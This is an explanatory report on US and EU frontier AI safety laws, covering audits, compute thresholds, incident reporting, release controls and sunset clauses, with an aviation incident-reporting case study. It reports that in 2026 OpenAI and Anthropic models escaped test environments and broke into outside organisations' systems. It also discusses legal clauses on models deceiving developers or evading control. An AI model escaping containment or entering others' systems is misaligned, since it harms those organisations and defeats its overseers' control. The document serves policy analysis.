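# Targeted AI safety rules: audits, thresholds, incident reports, release controls and sunset clauses

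## What audits, thresholds, incident reports, release controls and sunset clauses are

Targeted AI safety rules are laws that place specific duties on the few companies developing the most capable AI models. A company may have to report serious incidents to the government, submit to an outside audit, add safeguards once a model reaches a set level, or delay a model's release until it meets a condition. In the United States, California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

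### The terms

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That standard changes as the field advances, which makes it awkward to enforce, and legislators have preferred a numerical threshold. Under California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total covers all training, including later rounds that adjust the model's behaviour. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

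Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so theft of the weights is a safety risk as well as a commercial one. Legally, deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, except for outside testing. Internal use means that the company runs the model itself. A developer can lose control of a model before any customer has seen it, so California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months.

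Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come by a listed route:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
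- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover information that is already public elsewhere in similar form, or lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not cover most of what people ordinarily complain about in AI, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the European Union's rules are broader and include large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

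A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The state laws require large developers to write, publish and follow one.

### Four instruments

Four questions describe any of the instruments: what triggers the duty, who must act, who checks, and what follows from a failure.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who must act | Who checks | What follows from a failure |
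|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The calendar; once a year in Illinois | A large developer, which hires the auditor | An outside auditor, whose report also goes to the state | In Illinois, a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation |
| Threshold | A training run above a set size, or a test result showing a dangerous ability | The developer | Mostly the developer, which does its own counting and testing | A fine if a large developer breaks its own framework |
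| Incident report | An event on the legal list | The developer | A state emergency agency | A fine for a large developer that fails to report |
| Release control | A planned release, or a bad finding about a model already in use | The developer, which must hold back or withdraw the model | A government agency, an outside evaluator or a court, depending on the design | Fines, or a ban on further releases |

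A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, while an adequacy assessment also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a compliance audit, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must retain an auditor each year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

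Thresholds differ in what they measure. A computing threshold counts the operations used to train a model. A developer can usually work out before training whether a run will cross it, but the count measures danger only indirectly. A capability threshold concerns the danger itself, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon, and someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. The state laws use computing to decide who is covered and leave capability thresholds to each company's framework. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would instead base coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

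The scope of an incident-reporting rule depends on which events it lists. California and Illinois both use the term "critical safety incident" and list four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury; and deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of weights is therefore not reportable under that heading unless it 
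results in death or injury. Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone is hurt. Every frontier developer must report these incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

Release controls, also called deployment gating, are the least developed of the four in American AI law. The California and Illinois acts require a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. From 2027, the Illinois act also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. Neither act lets an official stop a model because it is unsafe.

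Thresholds, audits, incident reports and release controls depend on one another, as a proposal that combines them shows. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended that the US government cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic is one of the companies this would bind. Each covered developer would report critical safety incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a view on whether the company had judged its risks correctly. An agency could then seek fines, a halt to further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

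In one version of the plan, the agency could act only if a report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own estimate of the danger would not be enough. This release control depends on the quality of the evaluation. If developers can pick the most lenient evaluator, the agency will seldom have a finding to act on, and Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best of them at random. The other rules also depend on one another. A misplaced threshold exempts a dangerous developer from every other duty. Without a release control, an audit leads only to a published report and perhaps a fine. Incident reports reveal failures that the framework did not foresee and the auditor did not find, so they are the main source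 of evidence for moving the threshold or rewriting the framework.

### What "targeted" rules out

The word "targeted" has been used in this debate since at least 2024, when Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called for "surgical, careful regulation" and California's legislature wrote "targeted interventions" into the findings of its act. The word excludes two other ways of governing AI.

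Under a general licence, nobody may proceed without permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation, in which the government must clear a product before a company develops, produces or markets it, as US agencies do for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Under a targeted rule, a company may proceed unless a stated condition stops it. The difference shrinks when the condition is demanding. A law requiring every frontier model to pass a safety test before release would amount to a licence for a small class of products, so the record of drug and aircraft approval is relevant to AI release controls.

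Liability after harm needs no new statute. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the law professor Gregory Dickinson and the AI law fellow Kevin Frazier argue that courts can apply familiar doctrines on defective design and negligence to AI, and that lawsuits bring out facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. They accept narrow, temporary statutes where a risk is truly new and systemic. That exception covers much of this report's subject. Courts award damages only after an injury, and the harms that frontier laws address start at more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

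### Too early or too late

A rule written before anyone knows how a technology will cause harm may aim at the wrong thing, but waiting may let the harm happen first and gives companies and customers time to build their affairs around the technology as it stands. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British historian of science David Collingridge. He wrote that once the need for change is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

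In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to create biological and other dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed law at that point might have produced pointless compliance work and missed the real risks, so Anthropic backed disclosure rules first, hoping the disclosures would show which risks to target. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the dangers had arrived, above all in cyberattack, and wanted mandatory testing with a power to block release, but he worried that governments were already at least a year behind. Amodei is an interested party and his account flatters the company's earlier caution, but it does show that lawmakers may have little time to act between learning what the risks are and having to deal with them.

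The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Some involved new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as pollution from a new industrial process. Others were in civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to predict but a limited number of competent operators can build in layers of protection and share what they learn. According to the article, the hard cases include newly identified causes of harm and capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined.

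Frontier AI seems to have the unfavorable features on that list and some of the favorable ones. Its capabilities are about as diffuse as a technology's can be, but only a handful of companies have the money and computing power to work at the frontier, so a regulator has few places to watch. The article's optimism is also conditional, because letting regulation lag and then catch up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Catastrophic risks, as the state laws define them, may well cause damage that is both sudden and irreversible.

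Schuett and colleagues observe that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of what they must do. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules as regulators gain expertise. The state laws take a middle course, in which each company writes its own detailed rules in its framework and must by law follow them.

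### Sunset, sunrise and scheduled review

A legislature can also allow for the possibility that it is wrong by including a sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives the example of US rules that require a trucker who stops on the road to set out warning triangles. The requirement made sense until trucks began to drive themselves with nobody aboard to do it. With a sunset clause, such a rule would lapse unless someone could still justify it. The simplest sunset clauses require no evaluation before the law expires and suit emergency powers. Others require an evaluation before the renewal vote, and drafters must then decide what counts as success, how large a majority renewal needs, and whether a renewed law becomes permanent or gets another expiry date.

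A sunrise clause delays a law's start until some condition holds, for instance that the regulator has hired enough qualified staff. Dickinson and Frazier argue that audits and disclosures create only the appearance of oversight when no one in government can evaluate them. The Illinois audits start on January 1, 2028 whether or not competent auditors exist, so their start date is not a sunrise clause in this sense.

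A scheduled review leaves the law in force and requires someone to report on it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can make the change. CSIS notes that the European AI Office has more power and can itself designate a model below the EU's computing threshold as posing systemic risk. LawAI, a legal research organisation, commented on California's draft frontier policy report and advised the state to combine periodic review with a capable body that makes the updates and has the information and expertise it needs. Reviews do not always lead to changes. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22 agencies found that they changed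 the text nine times in ten.

If a legislature does nothing, a rule with a sunset clause expires and a rule under scheduled review stays in force, whether or not it works. A rule with a sunrise clause can be delayed indefinitely if nobody funds the regulator it depends on.

American frontier AI laws are too new to show which of these failures is more likely, or how well the four instruments work, but older industries have used all four. Aviation has long used incident reporting, and Indian factories have long had outside audits. Banks take on extra duties as they grow. Drugs and aircraft need approval before sale, and a US programme for security at chemical plants ended when Congress let its authority run out. These cases are useful because each applied one of the instruments to a real hazard and left enough of a record to judge the result, and because several went badly. Most concern mature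 technologies whose failures engineers or doctors already understood fairly well, so a result may not carry over to AI unless its cause is also present there. The questions for each case are therefore what the rule required, what happened and why.

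## The California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

The three state laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor every year. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate over the bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as a weaker sequel that tried to write those recommendations into law. Newsom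 signed it on September 29, 2025.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. The governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the New York text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The three acts now share most of their wording, and the table lists their differences.

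| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
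| First public summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |

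### Who is covered and what they must publish

All three acts apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and put the heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. New York's original bill was narrower because it also required more than $100 million in computing costs and set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people instead of 50. The amendment removed both differences, but some summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still list them. Unlike the other two, New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges.

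A company can come under these laws before it has a finished model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "frontier developer" to include anyone who has started a training run and intends to take it past the threshold.

The main document a large developer must write is its safety framework. The acts list ten topics for it in nearly identical wording. The company must describe how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must explain how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including that a model gets around the company's oversight. The remaining topics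 are mostly administrative and include which outside standards the company draws on, who in the company is responsible, and when it will revise the document.

The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, which bind it until it changes them. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change. A company could therefore weaken a commitment, follow the weaker version at once, and tell the public a month later.

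The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. The New York act also lets the new office write rules, including ones that require further reports or publications. The California and Illinois acts grant no comparable power. If frameworks turn out to be vague, New York's office could respond with new rules without waiting for the legislature.

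The second document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe whatever else they did to follow the framework. They can put all this in the model card or system card they already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

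Because a company may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, nobody outside the company has a right to see the report before the model is on sale. The report therefore cannot inform a decision about whether to release the model. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

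All three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers, which have revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, for failing to file the required disclosure statement. Fines this small will not deter a company that sees a large commercial advantage in breaking the rules. Any force the acts have probably comes from publicity and from the legal risk a company faces if it contradicts its own published promises.

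### Reporting an incident

The duty to report covers four kinds of critical safety incident, which are the same in all three states. The laws do not require reports of other events, however alarming.

The three acts start the reporting deadline for a listed incident at different points. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test and adds a second trigger, the company's own determination that there has been an incident. The reasonable-belief test may matter as much as the shorter deadline, because it prevents a slow investigation from delaying the report.

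If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. This rule is the same in all three states and also applies only to events on the list.

The incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. The states' reporting forms must also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The acts do not require it to find the cause or say what it has changed. The public can also submit reports, which the agencies may review but are not required to.

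The agency reviews what developers send and can share it with other parts of government. The public sees almost none of it, because all three acts exempt incident reports from public-records requests and provide only for a yearly summary with the details anonymised and combined. The acts cover only a handful of companies and there may be very few incidents, so anonymising the summary may remove most of what another developer could learn from it.

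California and New York may let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though the developer would still have to send New York copies of its reports. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require equivalent outside audits. Some federal bills would displace the state laws altogether, making these clauses irrelevant.

### A theft of model weights

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the list. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, when all three acts are in force, a large developer's security staff find that an outside group has copied the complete weights of the company's best model. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody knows what the thieves intend.

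The company has no duty to report the theft to any of the three states. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. The deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer, but here people deceived the developer. The remaining clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The weights might well be worth more than a billion dollars, and the acts count intangible property, but a catastrophic risk must involve the model doing something on a specified list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The theft involved no such act by the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, even if the company is convinced that the thieves will use the model to hurt people within days, because the theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

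Suppose the thieves then use the model to attack a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and on March 22 investigators give the developer good evidence that its model was involved. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by March 25 and to California by April 6. If more attacks look imminent, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. An anonymised mention of the incident might appear in the California and New York summaries due around January 2028, and in the Illinois summary due by January 2029.

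This sequence depends on the developer finding out. Thieves who run a stolen model on their own hardware leave no logs with the developer, which may never connect the model with the attack. The event would also probably not count if the thieves directed the attack themselves and injured no one, even if it caused $2 billion in damage, because the relevant part of the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

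Other laws might require the company to disclose the theft, and the state acts don't override them. The acts also give the company some reasons not to hide it. The company could not lawfully make public statements about its security that the theft made misleading, and it could be fined if it had ignored the security practices in its own framework. In California and Illinois, it also could not lawfully retaliate against an employee for going to the attorney general, if the employee works on these risks and reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

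Legislators could have used broader wording. An earlier text of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted theft or escape of the weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. California's act contains two definitions, and the wider one, in its whistleblower chapter, covers theft of the weights that leads to death, injury or damage to property. That definition helps decide which employees are protected but doesn't affect what the company must report.

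### Europe's graded deadlines

A company would have to report the same theft quickly in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models, and track and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means.

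METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared the Code with the state laws. Under the Code, the time allowed depends on the harm:

- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days if someone steals the model's weights or otherwise badly breaches the company's cybersecurity;
- ten days if a person dies;
- fifteen days if the incident seriously harms people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

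In the invented case, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report the theft to the European AI Office by March 6, whether or not anyone was hurt. One sensible reason for giving thefts a shorter deadline than deaths is that a warning about a theft can still prevent harm. Other companies can check for the same intruders, and governments can prepare for misuse.

The Code also requires far more than the states do after the first report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, set out the chain of events and describe the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. An investigator could learn more from these reports than from the short statement that California requires.

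The European rules have a weakness, however. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, meaning a working application such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, that leads to one of several harms. But the reporting duty for frontier developers falls on companies that provide *models*, the trained components inside those systems. The criticism is that the worst events at a frontier developer may involve no malfunctioning system. Thieves can copy the weights, or a model can misbehave inside the company before anyone has built a product on it. Read strictly, the Act's definition covers neither case until harm follows. The Code fills part of this gap by naming weight theft, but it is voluntary, and a company that had not signed could rely on the Act's narrower definition.

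The Code also differs from the state laws on release. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access. The public sees less than under the state laws, because the company sends its framework to the AI Office and has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code relies on the AI Office's private review of these documents, whereas California's law was designed to let outsiders criticise the companies' practices.

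### How the audit survived only in Illinois

Outsiders can't tell from the documents alone whether a company follows them. Soon after the California law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

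California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 later became law without an audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also required outside auditors, but MultiState reports that lawmakers removed the requirement in an early amendment, well before the negotiations with the governor. For a time, the bill still required safety protocols specific enough that a third party could readily tell whether the company had followed them. Only Illinois enacted an audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

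Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, rather than the whole act. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations. Section 10 contains the duties to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risks, avoid false statements and justify redactions. Incident reporting is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20, so neither is directly within the audit. The auditor can still ask whether the company followed the incident-handling procedure in its framework.

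A compliance audit may cover little. For example, a company's framework might require staff to give each new model multiple-choice questions about biology and treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, that managers reviewed the result before release, and that the transparency report summarised it accurately. The auditor would not assess whether the test could detect a model able to help build a weapon, which is why METR calls the audit procedural.

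The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which takes more judgement than the rest of the job. This includes checking whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch. The auditor must also explain any material departures from the rules and recommend ways to improve compliance, but these recommendations don't cover the choice of safeguards.

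The state sees less than the auditor does because it receives only the redacted report. Even when the emergency agency or the attorney general asks for access, the act grants it "with redactions". A bad report has no automatic consequence, so the attorney general would have to decide to sue, possibly without having read the most sensitive findings. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Developers must start following their frameworks and hiring auditors on the same day, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

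Audits of this kind also give companies an incentive to write vague promises, because an auditor has far more chances to find a violation when a developer promises exact tests at exact intervals than when it promises "appropriate" testing. New York's law counters that incentive by requiring detail, but it doesn't require an audit. A law that required both would be considerably stronger than any of the three current laws, assuming that auditors chosen and paid by the companies would report what they found.

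### The first year in practice

By December 2026, only California's law had been in force long enough to provide any experience of how it works, and little of that experience is public. When the legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though inconsistently, so the published frameworks are not evidence that the law changed much. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. The first official summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether the Office of Emergency Services has received many reports or none unless the state or a company discloses this. A fine would be easier to notice because the attorney general must seek it in court. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their acts before January 2027.

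The European AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the office privately, so much of its early work would be hidden from the public even if the office were active.

California's reporting rule did not apply in one important case that is public. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Pho reported in September that, in California's view, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

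The wording of the statute helps explain that. A model had plainly gone beyond its developer's control, but the statute covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The deception clause does not require injury, but a model can escape from a test without deceiving anyone. New York's earlier text might have covered the case because it listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", though only if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The public learned of these intrusions because the companies disclosed them, which is a poor basis for a reporting system.

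*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. On that view, a narrow definition of an incident is especially harmful because it excludes evidence the law is meant to collect. The report concludes that California still needs, among other things, better information on serious incidents and stronger evaluation. It treats how detailed frameworks should be as an open question of implementation. Several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

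Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which opposed California's bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. These changes address what happened at Hugging Face, but they would not clearly require a developer to disclose the theft of its model if no one had yet been hurt.

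## Aviation incident reporting

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 1975 (hosted by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA, 2022). According to the report, a controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles from the airport, without telling them how low they could safely fly. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. He noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route, but decided it did not apply to him.

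Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's *Safety Depends on "Lessons Learned"* (2006). The crew told their company, which had just begun to accept anonymous safety reports and had promised not to punish anyone for them. United contacted the Dulles tower and concluded that it did not need to make recommendations to the FAA. It sent a warning to its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never saw it.

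NASA's account of the accident focuses on a warning that United had and TWA lacked. The accident report adds that the FAA had been hearing about the problem for years. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. A better reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA, but it could not have made the FAA act on TWA's letter.

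### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975, but its administrator recognised that people would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that enforces the rules. Under an agreement made that August, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots, runs it. The ASRS began work in April 1976.

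Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send NASA a report about anything they think unsafe. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how these reports are handled. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, group reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. Reports are confidential but not anonymous at first, so NASA can ask about anything the reporter left out.

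A pilot who reports breaking a rule can still receive a formal finding of violation from the FAA. But the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

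If a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. NASA discusses the more important hazards with the FAA in a monthly call, but it cannot order anyone to make changes.

### Why accidents need a separate channel

Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents. The board's chair told a congressional committee that the law requires it to determine the cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the United States (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The board does not write aviation rules or punish those who break them. Because it is independent of the FAA, it can blame the regulator, as it did after the TWA 514 crash.

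Accidents are hard to hide, so compulsory reporting can capture nearly all of them. They also leave evidence that investigators can check against what people say. In the TWA case, investigators had altitude data, the charts, sworn testimony from FAA staff and the cockpit recording, in which the captain called 1,800 feet "the bottom".

A near miss may leave no evidence except the memories of the people involved. The United crew realized what they had done only when they looked at the chart again after landing. A law requiring them to report it would have been almost impossible to enforce, and the threat of a penalty would have given them a reason to stay silent. ASRS instead offers protection to people who report. This lets NASA hear about events that would otherwise stay hidden, but the accounts are mostly unverified and come only from people who chose to write.

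### The evidence that reporting improves safety

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most alerts concern fairly small problems. Between 2014 and 2023, the largest category, about a quarter of the total, was the condition and maintenance of airport facilities. After one alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and set a date to correct them.

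NASA chose these examples as successes, so they show that an alert can lead to a repair, but not how often that happens. NASA also says that ASRS contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

Better evidence comes from the railways, where NASA runs a similar system with the Federal Railroad Administration. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers four pilot sites over 12 years, using company safety records, interviews and staff surveys. Derailments fell at three sites, and injuries fell at one. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower in periods when staff used the system heavily.

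These are large effects, but the study covered only four sites, and railways willing to try such a system may have been improving anyway. The result at the second site is particularly hard to interpret because whatever led staff to report more may also have led them to work more carefully. In the railway system, unlike ASRS, teams from unions, management and the regulator review the reports and address the problems, so the study tested reporting together with a local means of acting on it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, later found that the railway regulator and NASA analysed the reports properly but fell short of leading practice in sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry. United's warning in 1974 failed at roughly the same step.

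US airline safety has improved greatly since ASRS began. The pilots' association AOPA contrasts an air disaster every year or so in the 1970s with a recent run of 15 years without a major crash. But TWA 514 also led to clearer language between pilots and controllers and to cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground, either of which could have prevented similar crashes. All the changes reached the whole country within a few years, so no group of American airlines had the alarms but not the reporting system, and nobody can separate their effects using the national accident rate.

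The number of voluntary reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing people are to report them, and these can move in opposite directions. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and, according to the trade publication AIN (2025), about 11,000 a month in 2025, but flying did not become 27 times more dangerous. When reports to a separate programme for charter operators fell during 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested that safety might have improved, that winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, or that fewer employees might have been taking part.

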